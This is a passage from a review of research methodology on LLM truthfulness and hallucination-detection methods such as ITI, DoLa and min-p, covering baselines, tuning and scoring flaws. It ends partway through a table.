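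To remove this advantage, Schaeffer and colleagues ran four samplers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used nine models, in base and instruction-tuned versions, and 31 temperatures, which control how random the sampling is. Basic sampling has only a temperature, but the other three samplers each have a setting of their own, which was tested at six values. They then drew the same number of settings for each sampler, varying that number from 1 to 100, and compared the best scores. Min-p was no better than the others. After its inventors pointed out a mistake in the prompt format, min-p was ahead on 2 of 12 models in a second run.

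The test's design favours ties. At temperature zero, every sampler takes the most probable token, so all give the same answers. As more settings are drawn for each sampler, they are more likely to include a temperature at or near zero, and if such temperatures suit mathematics, the samplers' best scores converge. The test is fair for someone who wants the highest accuracy, but it provides little evidence about min-p at high temperatures, where its inventors saw its main benefit.

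The ratings by human readers are more informative on that point. The min-p paper had left out a third of them, those for basic sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues put them back and ran 12 comparisons, using only the ratings for the high-diversity settings. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of these, but after correcting for the number of tests it was significantly better in only 1, for quality at temperature 3, the highest tested. In a second round of ratings, min-p again led mainly in conditions where all samplers did worse than they did elsewhere. Min-p may therefore make a bad setting less bad, but that is of little use to anyone who is free to lower the temperature.

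### How much an unchanged model appears to improve

Another kind of audit measures the gain that appears when nothing has changed. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied it to self-improvement, in which a model trains on its own selected answers. Researchers often test whether such training "expands" what a model can do by counting the problems it never solved in, say, 128 attempts before training but solved at least once in 128 attempts afterwards.

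Xu and colleagues ran the same count on two evaluations of Qwen3-8B, an open model, with no training in between. The model failed 25 of 60 competition mathematics problems on the first evaluation and solved 7 of those 25 on the second, which counts as 28% "expansion". The average over 110 such comparisons was 17.6%. Models trained on their own answers scored between 17% and 36%, so this statistic did not separate them from the unchanged model. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, scored clearly higher, at 55% to 67%.

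Xu and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a more careful test. They pooled eleven evaluations of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 attempts per problem, and picked out the 22 problems it solved at most five times. Distillation significantly improved the model's performance on 8 to 11 of them, while three forms of self-training did so on 0 to 2. The evidence was inconclusive for the ten problems that the untrained model never solved. The number of attempts given to the baseline also affects the result in a dispute over reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues cite 2025 work in which base models overtook their trained versions when both had many attempts per problem.

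On real servers, greedy decoding sometimes gives different answers to the same question, mainly because requests run together in batches. When Xu and colleagues put 200 mathematics problems through the same model twice, 16 verdicts changed with 64 requests running at once, and 4 changed with one request at a time. If verdicts on TruthfulQA changed at the higher rate, about 65 of the 817 would flip between two runs of an unmodified model, and the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point from this effect alone.

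### Hallucination detection, the closest case

Hallucination detectors are meant to flag false answers, often using the same internal activations that steering methods modify. The usual metric is AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false answer as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

To compute a detector's AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are false. Many labelled an answer false if it shared too few words with the reference answer, as measured by ROUGE. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows that this method penalises long answers. Those of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual cutoff, whether or not they were correct. A detector that mostly responds to length therefore scores well. Repeating the same content four times raised one AUROC from 0.852 to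 0.964.

The study then replaced word overlap with an LLM judge, which agreed much better with human readers on 200 answers. With Mistral 7B on questions from Google searches, the AUROC of perplexity as a detector fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the new score, and the drop relative to the original score is 31%. But with Llama 3.1 8B, three of the six detectors did slightly better on average under the new labels.

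The most striking result is how well answer length does as a detector. With a few worked examples in the prompt and the judge's labels, *The Illusion of Progress* reports these averages over three sets of questions:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the complex detectors | 0.784 | 0.732 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
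| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

Length comes within 0.02 to 0.03 of the best detector on each model, but only if one picks the best length measure for that model after seeing the scores. Of the three length measures, variation in length does best on Llama and worst on Mistral. Average length is the safer comparison, and it trails the best detector by 0.06 on Llama and 0.02 on Mistral. That is still a poor result for the detectors, because average length beats several of them on Mistral.

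Tests can reveal the answer. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) ran 22 detectors on six collections of questions and found that four of the collections put both the correct and the false answer in the prompt. Its control, which compares only the wording of the answers and never looks inside the model, scored 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular test of this kind.

The control uses the reference answer, so its score shows that wording could reveal the label, not that a given detector relied on wording. More direct evidence comes from a re-run of the researchers' own detector, a classifier trained on changes between the model's layers. It scored 0.96 on the usual form of HaluEval and 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely, a drop of 0.34. Hussain and Kantarcioglu put the inflation across such tests at up to 0.43.

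Some detectors still did well on HaluBench, where no answers appear in the prompt. The new detector and a simpler classifier from 2023 both scored 0.91 with Llama 3.3 70B. The 2023 classifier had scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, so that flawed test made one of the best methods look weak. On RAGTruth, which tests answers based on retrieved documents, the study's text gives every detector a score between 0.43 and 0.57, but its results table lists one at 0.78 and another at 0.39.

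The two audits also report different results for INSIDE, a detector that measures how much activations vary between repeated answers. *The Illusion of Progress* reports averages of 0.66 to 0.75 with judge labels, depending on the model and the prompt. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report 0.50 on HaluBench, which is no better than chance. The audits used different questions and models, so both results may be correct, but neither shows how well the method works in general.

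TruthfulQA is one of the four collections with answers in the prompt. On it, the wording control scores 0.69 and the best detector with a clean result scores 0.75. These scores make it more likely that ITI's probes, which were trained on the same benchmark, partly detect how people phrase misconceptions. They also weaken the case that LLaMA-7B "knows" more than it says.

### How far the analogy goes

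We can't estimate from these audits what share of published gains is false, because researchers audit fields that they already suspect or papers that have attracted attention, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with min-p. An audit that confirmed every result would probably also be harder to publish. The recommender study is less selective, because for its first version the researchers searched the proceedings of four conferences for relevant papers. But it covers only one field, and only methods that they could reproduce. Some audits had reassuring results, such as the re-tests of ImageNet classifiers that found little overfitting.

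The size of the correction doesn't carry over to truthfulness methods either. Comparing methods under equal conditions reversed the ranking of language models, cut the lead in metric learning to a few points on two datasets, and left a large gap between image generators on celebrity photographs. Averaging these results wouldn't give a sensible discount for a truthfulness gain that nobody has re-tested.

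Poor tuning of baselines also affects comparisons differently for inference-time methods. The LSTM was a weak baseline because nobody had properly searched its half a dozen settings. An unmodified language model under greedy decoding has no such settings, and ITI has only two main ones. Poor tuning of the unmodified model therefore can't explain ITI's 13-point gain over it. The baseline's prompt can be improved, however, and few-shot prompting helped LLaMA-7B more than ITI did. The audits of training methods are thus most relevant to claims that steering beats prompting or fine-tuning. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, tests those claims directly.

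Lucic and colleagues needed nearly seven years of processor time to compare image generators, so it is understandable that authors copied old numbers. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model 817 questions takes little computing, which makes a missing baseline harder to excuse and a mistake easier for others to find. It also makes it easy to try dozens of settings without keeping count. A thorough audit can still take a lot of computing. The mathematics runs for min-p took about 6,000 hours on A100 processors because they covered so many models and settings.

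The lessons about scoring apply best to truthfulness research, because truthfulness and hallucination-detection papers share benchmarks and judges. But a flawed score doesn't necessarily inflate a gain. If the same rule grades the model before and after modification, its errors largely cancel, unless the method changes something the rule wrongly rewards. Answer length and refusals are the obvious candidates. For example, TruthfulQA's truth score rewards refusals, and ITI produces more of them at high strength.

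## What the original papers compared themselves with

Authors choose their own baselines, so a paper's tables often show how demanding the comparison was. ITI comes first here because later papers use it as a baseline and its inventors tested a strong, simple alternative that most of those papers leave out.

### ITI against prompting and fine-tuning

For their main comparison on LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues gave every method 5% of TruthfulQA's questions, or about 41, and averaged the results over three runs.

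| Method | Combined score (true × informative) | True | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 |
| ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| Few-shot prompting and ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 |

Few-shot prompting's 6-point lead over ITI came from informativeness, because the two were almost equally truthful. Dividing the combined score by the truth score implies that all the few-shot answers were informative, compared with 89% of ITI's. On multiple choice, where the model can't refuse to answer, few-shot prompting gained 6.8 points and ITI gained 0.2.

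Fine-tuning made the model nearly as truthful as ITI did, but only about 77% of its answers were informative. Fine-tuning may have been a weak baseline, though. Li and colleagues trained all of the model's weights on the 41 questions, alternating with ordinary web text to limit how far the model drifted. They describe a search for ITI's settings but none for fine-tuning. They expected training all the weights to do at least as well as cheaper kinds of fine-tuning, but that is doubtful with so few examples.

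The prompt used 5% of the questions according to the main text, but 10% according to an appendix. ITI used 5%, plus another 5% to choose its settings. If the appendix is right, the two methods used the same amount of data in total, and the prompt had an advantage only if the questions used to choose ITI's settings are left out.

Few-shot prompting's 6-point lead over ITI is less certain than it looks. In a related experiment that used half of the questions to find the directions, ITI's combined score had a standard deviation of 0.0495 over five runs. This figure must be a fraction, equal to about 5 percentage points, because a single answer out of 817 is worth 0.12 points. If the main comparison varied as much, an average of three runs would have a standard error of 2.9 points. Few-shot prompting's lead would then be about two standard errors, and ITI's 13-point gain over the unmodified model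 would be more than four. The paper gives no standard deviation for few-shot prompting.

### The headline result has no prompting row

The abstract leads with a much larger gain on Alpaca, where ITI raised the combined score from 32.5 to 65.1. On Vicuna, another version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, the score rose from 51.5 to 74.0. The table with these results compares each model only with and without ITI, and doesn't include few-shot prompting or further fine-tuning.

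ITI also had about ten times as much data here. Li and colleagues split TruthfulQA in two, used one half to find the directions and the other to test them, and then swapped the halves. A prompt can't hold 400 questions, so it was fair not to match the data exactly. But Alpaca has the same architecture as LLaMA-7B, so the prompt that worked for LLaMA-7B would have fitted. That prompt took LLaMA-7B to 49.5, 17 points above unmodified Alpaca.

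The extra data probably doesn't explain the size of the gain. On LLaMA-7B, ITI scored 42.3 with half of the questions and 43.5 with 5% of them, and Li and colleagues found that truthfulness levelled off early as they added training questions. Alpaca may respond better to steering, but it may also respond better to a good prompt. Without a row for prompted Alpaca, nobody can tell how much of the 32.6 points a prompt would have gained.

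### How Li and colleagues chose the settings

Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and a strength of 15 using 81 questions, with 5% of the full set for training and 5% for validation. They chose "by considering multiple scores", so they weighed truthfulness against side effects instead of taking the top combined score. In the split-half experiments, they never tested a question with directions found using that question. The 81 questions seem to be among the 817 scored later, but they make up only a tenth of the test and influenced only the number of heads and the strength.

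The paper's best control replaces the truthful direction with a random one. This tests whether the effect depends on the truthful direction or would come from any similar disturbance to the activations.

| Direction | Best strength | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | – | 30.5 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 |
| Contrast-consistent search, which finds directions without truth labels | 5 | 33.4 |
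| Weights of the probe | 15 | 34.8 |
| Average of true answers minus average of false ones | 20 | 42.3 |

Li and colleagues searched for the best strength separately for each direction, a good practice that many papers skip. The best strengths ranged from 5 to 20, so using the winning direction's strength for all of them could have made the others look worse than they are. The best direction beat the random one by 11 points, more than twice the standard deviation between runs, so the choice of direction matters and not just the disturbance.

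Li and colleagues also applied the same directions and settings to three other benchmarks without retuning. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google searches), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a test of academic subjects. For the first two, the model had to prefer the right answer to a plausible false one written by GPT-4. These gains are evidence against the idea that ITI merely learned the style of TruthfulQA's answers. However, the only baseline was again the unmodified model, and its score differs between papers. *Adaptive Activation Steering*, which followed the same procedure on Natural Questions, reports 50.6% for unmodified LLaMA-7B, almost as high as the 51.3% Li and colleagues report with ITI.

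### Five later papers

Later papers could use ITI's table as a model. The five below each propose a refinement of steering or contrastive decoding and use ITI or DoLa as a baseline.

- *Adaptive Activation Steering* proposes ACT, which uses several steering vectors for different kinds of error and steers harder when a probe rates the activations as less truthful.
- Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, propose FASB. It monitors the answer as the model writes it, and if a probe detects a problem, it deletes the last few tokens and rewrites them with steering.
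- Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, do contrastive decoding with an amateur made by removing several layers from the model.
- Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, propose A-LQR, which uses control theory to calculate how far to push each layer.
- Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, propose LinEAS, which trains the interventions in all layers together. They test it on toxic language instead of truthfulness, but their comparison shows how effort can differ between methods.

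| Paper | Compared with | Settings tried for the new method | Settings tried for rivals | What guided the choice | Rivals' scores | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Activation Steering* | Few-shot prompting, ITI, three other steering methods | Grid search, size not stated | Grid search, size not stated | Not stated | Re-run | Released |
| Cheng and colleagues | ITI, five other steering methods | Five strengths, thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 | Not stated | Not stated | ITI re-run, ACT apparently copied, others not stated | Promised |
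| Yu and colleagues (8B model) | Greedy decoding, DoLa, two other decoding methods | Three to eight removed layers, contrast strengths of 1.0 to 1.5 | Two for DoLa, 16 and 9 for the others | A validation run on each benchmark | Re-run | Released |
| Skifstad and colleagues | ITI, six other steering methods | Tuned | Tuned | The main scores | Re-run | Released |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | One prompt, ITI, three other light methods, reinforcement learning | Best layer type | Best layer type for some, ITI's strength searched, two methods at default strength | Best toxicity results | Re-run | Promised |

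Only one of the four papers on truthfulness tests few-shot prompting, although it had performed strongly in ITI's table. The evidence of unequal tuning is more mixed. Yu and colleagues give search ranges for every method, Skifstad and colleagues state that they tuned the competing methods too, and *Adaptive Activation Steering* reports a separate search for each direction. The clearest imbalance is in LinEAS, where Rodríguez and colleagues tuned ITI's intervention strength but ran two other methods at their default settings. Five hand-picked papers can't show how common these problems are in the field.

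Cheng and colleagues give the least information about the competing methods. On six multiple-choice tasks outside TruthfulQA, their stated ranges for FASB allow 26 strengths and four thresholds, or 104 combinations. On COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, FASB raised accuracy from 64.4% to 90.0%, while the best competing method reached 66.6%. A gain that large is unlikely to be luck, but readers can't tell whether the competing methods were tuned with a similar search.

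On TruthfulQA, the best strength for FASB also depends on the score used to choose it. The combined score peaks at a strength of 60, where the multiple-choice score MC2 is 66.6. At 100, MC2 rises to 74.4, but only 18.5% of the free-form answers are informative. Someone who tuned FASB on multiple choice alone would therefore end up with a model that rarely gives informative answers.

### Mistakes in the rivals' rows

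Copying scores from another paper can weaken a baseline by accident. Cheng and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, and their table gives ACT 28.8 on MC1 and 45.2 on MC2, both lower than the unmodified model's scores. *Adaptive Activation Steering* reports these same scores for ACT on the original LLaMA-7B, an older and weaker model. For ACT on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, it reports 36.7 and 54.0. Cheng and colleagues write that a simpler version of FASB beats ACT by 17.3 points on MC1. With ACT's LLaMA-2-7B-Chat score, the lead would be 9.4 points.

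In the table in Skifstad and colleagues, two of the rival methods have identical truthfulness scores for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, down to the error margins, so at least one row in each pair must be wrong. This probably doesn't change the ranking, because other rivals did better on both models.

Comparing A-LQR with those stronger baselines is more informative than comparing it with the unmodified model alone. On Llama-3-8B, A-LQR raised the combined score by 17 points, from 46.2 to 63.6. A simpler controller that Skifstad and colleagues built as an extra baseline reached 63.0, a difference well within the error margin. On three other models, A-LQR scored 4 to 6 points higher than the best competing method and 19 to 29 points higher than the unmodified model. On the two larger of those models, it also lowered the MMLU score by about 7 points.

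### ITI gained less as a rival than as a new method

Because so many papers include ITI, its results can be compared across research groups.

| Tested by | Model | Unmodified | With ITI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 43.5 | +13.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Alpaca | 32.5 | 65.1 | +32.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Vicuna | 51.5 | 74.0 | +22.5 |
| *Adaptive Activation Steering* | LLaMA-7B | 23.0 | 28.6 | +5.6 |
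| Cheng and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 66.5 | 76.1 | +9.6 |
| Skifstad and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 | 47.5 | −1.1 |
| Skifstad and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 46.2 | 53.2 | +7.0 |
| Skifstad and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 | 57.0 | +3.8 |
| Skifstad and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3 | 53.2 | −2.1 |

Every gain that ITI's inventors measured is larger than any that a competitor measured. This could be because researchers tune their own method harder than its rivals, but the newer models may also leave less for ITI to correct, and the judges differ. *Adaptive Activation Steering* used the same model and the same share of the questions as Li and colleagues, and found less than half the gain. Its judge also scored the unmodified model more than 7 points lower, so we can't tell from these figures whether the smaller gain comes from a stricter judge or a less careful version of ITI.

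### When the prompt makes the baseline weak

The largest gain in the five papers depends on the prompt that the unmodified model received. Yu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a common TruthfulQA prompt, which tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain. Li and colleagues had used the same instruction with LLaMA-7B, which mostly ignored it and gave informative answers about 97% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is newer and follows instructions, and under greedy decoding 88.9% of its answers were true but only 42.0% were informative.

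PruneCD raised the share of true answers by 4 points, to 92.8%, and the share of informative answers by 43 points, to 85.2%. The combined score rose from 37.3 to 79.0, and nearly all of that gain comes from informativeness. Yu and colleagues explain that with PruneCD the model often writes "I have no comment" and then adds a short reason, and the judges count such answers as both true and informative.

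An answer with a reason is better than a bare refusal, but asking for a reason in the prompt or deleting the instruction might achieve the same thing, and Yu and colleagues tried neither. They also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely and so could discourage a stock phrase that is already in the prompt. They don't make clear whether greedy decoding had the same penalty. On benchmarks where refusals matter less, PruneCD's gains over greedy decoding were much smaller. The share of exactly matching answers rose from 67.0% to 67.5% on TriviaQA and from 37.0% to 37.6% on Natural Questions.

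A prompting baseline isn't necessarily strong either. Rodríguez and colleagues tried a single instruction, "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:", which made three of the four models more toxic on one of their two tests. From that one wording, they concluded that prompting doesn't work for these models. In another experiment, which asked a model to bring two given concepts into a story, they called prompting a strong baseline. It succeeded 17% of the time, and their own method, LinEAS, 19%. To their credit, they also compared LinEAS with a model that had an unfair advantage, because it was trained by reinforcement learning against the same classifier that scored the toxicity tests.

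### Can prompting and steering be combined?

Li and colleagues respond to the objection that few-shot prompting beats ITI by arguing that users can combine the two, since prompting changes the text and steering changes the activations. *Adaptive Activation Steering* makes the same argument for ACT. If this argument is right, the relevant comparison is between the same good prompt with and without steering, which both papers tested.

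| Method added to few-shot prompting | Model | Prompting alone | With the method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, tested by Li and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 49.5 | 51.4 | +1.9 |
| ITI, tested in *Adaptive Activation Steering* | LLaMA-7B | 39.5 | 39.4 | −0.1 |
| ACT | LLaMA-7B | 39.5 | 46.6 | +7.1 |
| ACT | LLaMA-13B | 43.4 | 46.0 | +2.6 |
| ACT | LLaMA-33B | 42.8 | 49.6 | +6.8 |
| ACT | LLaMA-65B | 48.8 | 50.4 | +1.6 |

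The defence is weak for ITI. The 1.9-point gain is less than half the standard deviation between runs in the related experiment, and the multiple-choice score didn't change. The combined score didn't improve in the second test. In both tests the answers became more truthful (by 4 and 6 points) but less informative, which cancelled some or all of the benefit.

The evidence for ACT is stronger, since it improved on the few-shot prompt at all four model sizes. Two of the gains, 7.1 and 6.8 points, are large enough to take seriously, but the other two are small for a test of 817 questions. These scores come from an automatic judge, which may have overstated ACT's gains. When ten human experts rated answers from LLaMA-7B without the few-shot prompt, ACT raised the share rated true by 24.5 points, compared with 34 points in the automatic scores. But on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the gain was slightly larger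 in the experts' ratings.

Even when few-shot prompting and steering work well together, their combined gain is smaller than the sum of their separate gains. On LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompting alone gained 16.5 points over the unmodified model and ACT alone gained 16.1, but together they gained 23.6 instead of 32.6. The overlap is greater with ITI, which gained 13 points without few-shot prompting but only 1.9 when added to it. A gain over an unprompted model therefore overstates what steering offers to someone who already has a good prompt. The abstract of *Adaptive Activation Steering* reports an increase of 142% for LLaMA. That figure compares the share of true answers with and without ACT, ignoring informativeness, and the unmodified model had no few-shot examples. When both models have few-shot examples and the score combines truthfulness with informativeness, the increase is 18%.

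## Re-running DoLa on ten models and correcting its scoring

Other groups measured smaller gains from ITI, but their judges and models differed too much to show why. The evidence on DoLa is firmer, because its multiple-choice scores need no judge and Da Silva and colleagues recomputed them on ten models. They found that DoLa does little for most models and that its original TruthfulQA scores include a bonus for long answers.

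### How DoLa chooses a token

A transformer normally predicts the next token from its last layer. An output matrix turns that layer's vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum to give probabilities. DoLa applies the same matrix to earlier layers to get a rough prediction from each one. It then takes three steps for every new token.

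1. It picks the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final one, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions.
2. It applies the plausibility constraint of contrastive decoding, with α as the cutoff fraction.
3. It scores each remaining token *w* by F(w) = log q_final(w) − log q_early(w), and applies softmax to turn these scores back into probabilities.

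In a hypothetical example, the final layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.45 and "Olympia" 0.40, while the earlier layer gives them 0.40 and 0.10. The ratio of final to earlier probability is 1.125 for "Seattle" and 4 for "Olympia". If these are the only two candidates, DoLa gives "Olympia" a probability of 78%.

Chuang and colleagues choose the layer separately for each token because predictions stop changing at different layers. In LLaMA-7B, predictions for names and dates were still changing in the last few layers, while predictions for words such as "was" and "the" had stopped changing by the middle layers. They divided the layers into two to four ranges, used half of TruthfulQA to choose the range for the other half, and considered only even-numbered layers. In their tests, DoLa slowed generation by 1 to 8%.

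They reported these scores, with the unmodified model first and DoLa second:

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | Free answers, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 19.2 → 32.1 | 26.9 → 40.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 20.8 → 34.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 24.2 → 34.0 | 31.7 → 49.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 22.7 → 34.3 | 34.8 → 49.2 |

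DoLa raised MC2 by 13 to 23 points, but MC1 hardly changed on the three larger models. Gains were also smaller, between 0.2 and 3.7 points, on FACTOR, a benchmark where the model must rank the one accurate continuation of a passage above three inaccurate ones.

### Ten models from seven families

Da Silva and colleagues retested LLaMA-7B and added nine models not covered in the original paper. They tried four layer ranges with α at 0.1, kept the best range, and then tried six values of α, for a total of nine different settings per model and benchmark. They scored every answer with the softmax in place.

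On TruthfulQA, they reported the setting with the highest MC1. They mention no separate validation questions, so they seem to have chosen it on the same questions they used for the final score. The unmodified model had no such search, so any luck in picking the best of nine settings favours DoLa, which makes a result of no gain more convincing.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR (news) |
|---|---|---|---|
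| LLaMA-7B | 25.7 → 31.8 | 40.6 → 52.0 | 58.5 → 62.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 22.5 → 26.1 | 37.2 → 52.5 | 51.3 → 48.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.5 → 28.9 | 43.4 → 43.9 | 72.2 → 72.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.0 → 31.7 | 48.8 → 48.8 | 75.6 → 75.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6 → 31.6 | 48.1 → 48.2 | 75.8 → 76.2 |
| OLMo 7B | 25.1 → 25.1 | 39.6 → 39.5 | 66.6 → 66.5 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69.3 → 68.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 35.0 → 34.0 | 52.4 → 53.7 | 83.2 → 82.1 |
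| Llama 3 70B | 36.8 → 35.4 | 58.2 → 55.8 | 84.8 → 85.7 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44.2 → 39.2 | 62.6 → 46.0 | 82.2 → 82.4 |

The study's main text and appendix give different TruthfulQA baselines for three models. The figures above for Qwen 2 7B come from the main text, because the appendix baseline is identical, to four decimal places, to one of DoLa's results. With the appendix baseline, the model would show a gain of less than 2 points instead of a loss. The figures for the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models come from the appendix, because their baselines in the main text match DoLa's scores on at least two of the three metrics.

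Only LLaMA-7B improves clearly on both benchmarks. Pythia gains on TruthfulQA but loses 3 points on FACTOR. MC1 rises by at most 0.4 points on the other eight models, and on one of them, Qwen 2 72B, it falls by 5 points.

The gain on LLaMA-7B also depends on switching off the plausibility constraint. With the constraint off (α = 0), the model's MC1 is 31.8, but at α = 0.1 it is 25.5, slightly below the unmodified model. Chuang and colleagues state that they set α to 0.1, but their scores for LLaMA-7B with softmax (31.9, 52.2 and 28.2 on the three metrics) almost exactly match what Da Silva and colleagues found at 0. The original TruthfulQA runs therefore probably had no constraint. Pythia's gain also came at α = 0, which cut its FACTOR accuracy to 28% (guessing would give 25%).

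DoLa's lack of improvement on newer models depends on choosing settings by MC1. For OLMo, raising α to 0.75 increases MC2 by 11 points, while MC1 and MC3 fall slightly. For Llama 2 7B and Mistral, setting α to 0.9 increases MC2 by 8 and 5 points respectively but lowers MC1 by more than 4. Someone who reported only MC2 could have presented DoLa as a success on all three models.

### Why most models don't respond

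Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers on TruthfulQA. Both started low and rose sharply at the same layer, which contradicts the idea behind DoLa and means that an earlier layer offers little help in telling them apart.

They could not explain why models differ. They suspected a second stage of pretraining that some recent models go through, but OLMo already showed the late rise after 100 billion training tokens, long before that stage. They also found no pattern when they compared architectural features such as layer count and vocabulary size.

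Chuang and colleagues had themselves reported that DoLa lowered GPT-2 Medium's FACTOR news score from 41.0 to 22.2. They suggested that small models store too little factual knowledge for their layers to differ. Small size cannot be the whole explanation, because models with 70 billion parameters did not benefit on TruthfulQA either.

### A score that rewards long answers

For TruthfulQA's multiple-choice form, Chuang and colleagues left out the softmax and added up the raw values of F for an answer's tokens, instead of their log-probabilities. They omitted the softmax only there, because they had found that scores were higher without it, and they disclosed the choice in an appendix.

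In the same appendix, LLaMA-7B with DoLa has an MC2 of 63.8 without the softmax and 52.2 with it. The unmodified model scores 40.6, so half of the 23-point gain came from leaving out the softmax. MC1 changes by only 0.3 points.

Correct scoring favours short answers, but raw scoring can favour long ones. F is positive whenever the final layer gives a token a higher probability than the earlier layer did, as it usually does for the words of a fluent answer. Da Silva and colleagues report that all the values were positive. That can't be true of the whole vocabulary, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, but longer answers get higher totals as long as it is true of most tokens in the answers.

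Da Silva and colleagues don't derive the size of this bonus, but it follows from DoLa's formula under one simplifying assumption. Suppose that the early layer carries no information and gives each of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA's vocabulary the same probability. Then

F(w) = log q_final(w) − log(1/32,000) = log q_final(w) + 10.4

With the softmax, the constant cancels and DoLa gives exactly the same probabilities as the unmodified model. Without it, an answer of *n* tokens scores

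log P(answer) + 10.4 · n

Take a short false answer and a long true one, with invented log-probabilities:

| Answer | Tokens | Log-probability | Sum of raw F values |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 4 | −6 | −6 + 41.5 = 35.5 |
| True | 9 | −14 | −14 + 93.4 = 79.4 |

Correct scoring puts the false answer ahead by 8, and raw scoring puts the true one ahead by 44. Only the scoring differs between the two columns. If the true answer were shorter, the bonus would help the false answer, so raw scoring raises the benchmark score only if true answers are often longer. Da Silva and colleagues found several questions where DoLa was marked right because the correct answer was the longest.

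Mistral, which also has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, fits the assumption well. When scored correctly, DoLa barely changes MC2 on Mistral (48.1 to 48.2) or OLMo (39.6 to 39.5). Raw scoring instead gives 62.8 for Mistral and 61.2 for OLMo, which look like gains of about 15 and 22 points.

LLaMA-7B fits the assumption less well. DoLa changes the model's scores even with the softmax, so its earlier layers must carry some information. But contrasting with an earlier layer's partly formed prediction seems to matter little for the headline MC2 score. In another appendix test, Chuang and colleagues always subtracted the prediction of the word-embedding layer, which has processed no context, and MC2 reached 61.7, only 2 points below the full method.

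One of the paper's results is harder to explain this way. Always subtracting layer 30 of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers gave an MC2 of 68.3, higher than DoLa, and a layer so close to the output should be far from uniform. Long answers can still get a bonus if their tokens keep gaining probability in the last two layers. Scoring with the softmax would separate this bonus from a real effect, but the paper doesn't report that score.

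### The same gain without DoLa

Da Silva and colleagues tested the length bonus directly with a control that uses no earlier layer. They took the unmodified model's logits, subtracted the smallest so that none was negative, added 20 to each, and summed them over the answer without a softmax. For LLaMA-7B the results were:

| What they scored | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model, correct scoring | 25.7 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
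| DoLa, correct scoring | 31.8 | 52.0 | 28.0 |
| DoLa, raw scoring | 31.6 | 61.8 | 30.1 |
| Unmodified model, 20 added to every logit | 31.8 | 61.5 | 30.0 |

The last two rows are nearly identical. Adding the same number to every logit can't give a model any knowledge, so a score of about 62 on MC2 isn't evidence that DoLa brought out facts. Da Silva and colleagues chose 20 as the number to add because it raised the scores most, so the control was lightly tuned. Still, it beat raw-scored DoLa on MC1 for all ten models.

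The unmodified model matches DoLa when it gets the same bonus per token that the raw scores give DoLa. One could argue with some merit that the bonus makes up for correct scoring being unfair to long answers, but both models would then need it. The bonus is also far larger than needed for that. In the invented example, 1.6 points per token would make the two answers score equally, and the raw score adds 10.4.

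The control doesn't account for all of DoLa's gains on LLaMA-7B. With correct scoring, DoLa still gains 6 points on MC1 and 11 on MC2. It also gains 4 on FACTOR, where the original paper had kept the softmax.

### Did later papers inherit the scoring?

At least one later paper seems to have given the length bonus to the baseline as well. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LayerCake*, contrast the normal model with a copy that can't attend to certain words. They took their TruthfulQA evaluation from SLED, another method that compares layers. Their scores for unmodified models look much more like Da Silva and colleagues' length-biased control than like correct scoring (MC1 / MC2 / MC3):

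| Unmodified model | Da Silva and colleagues, correct scoring | Da Silva and colleagues, 20 added | Wu and colleagues |
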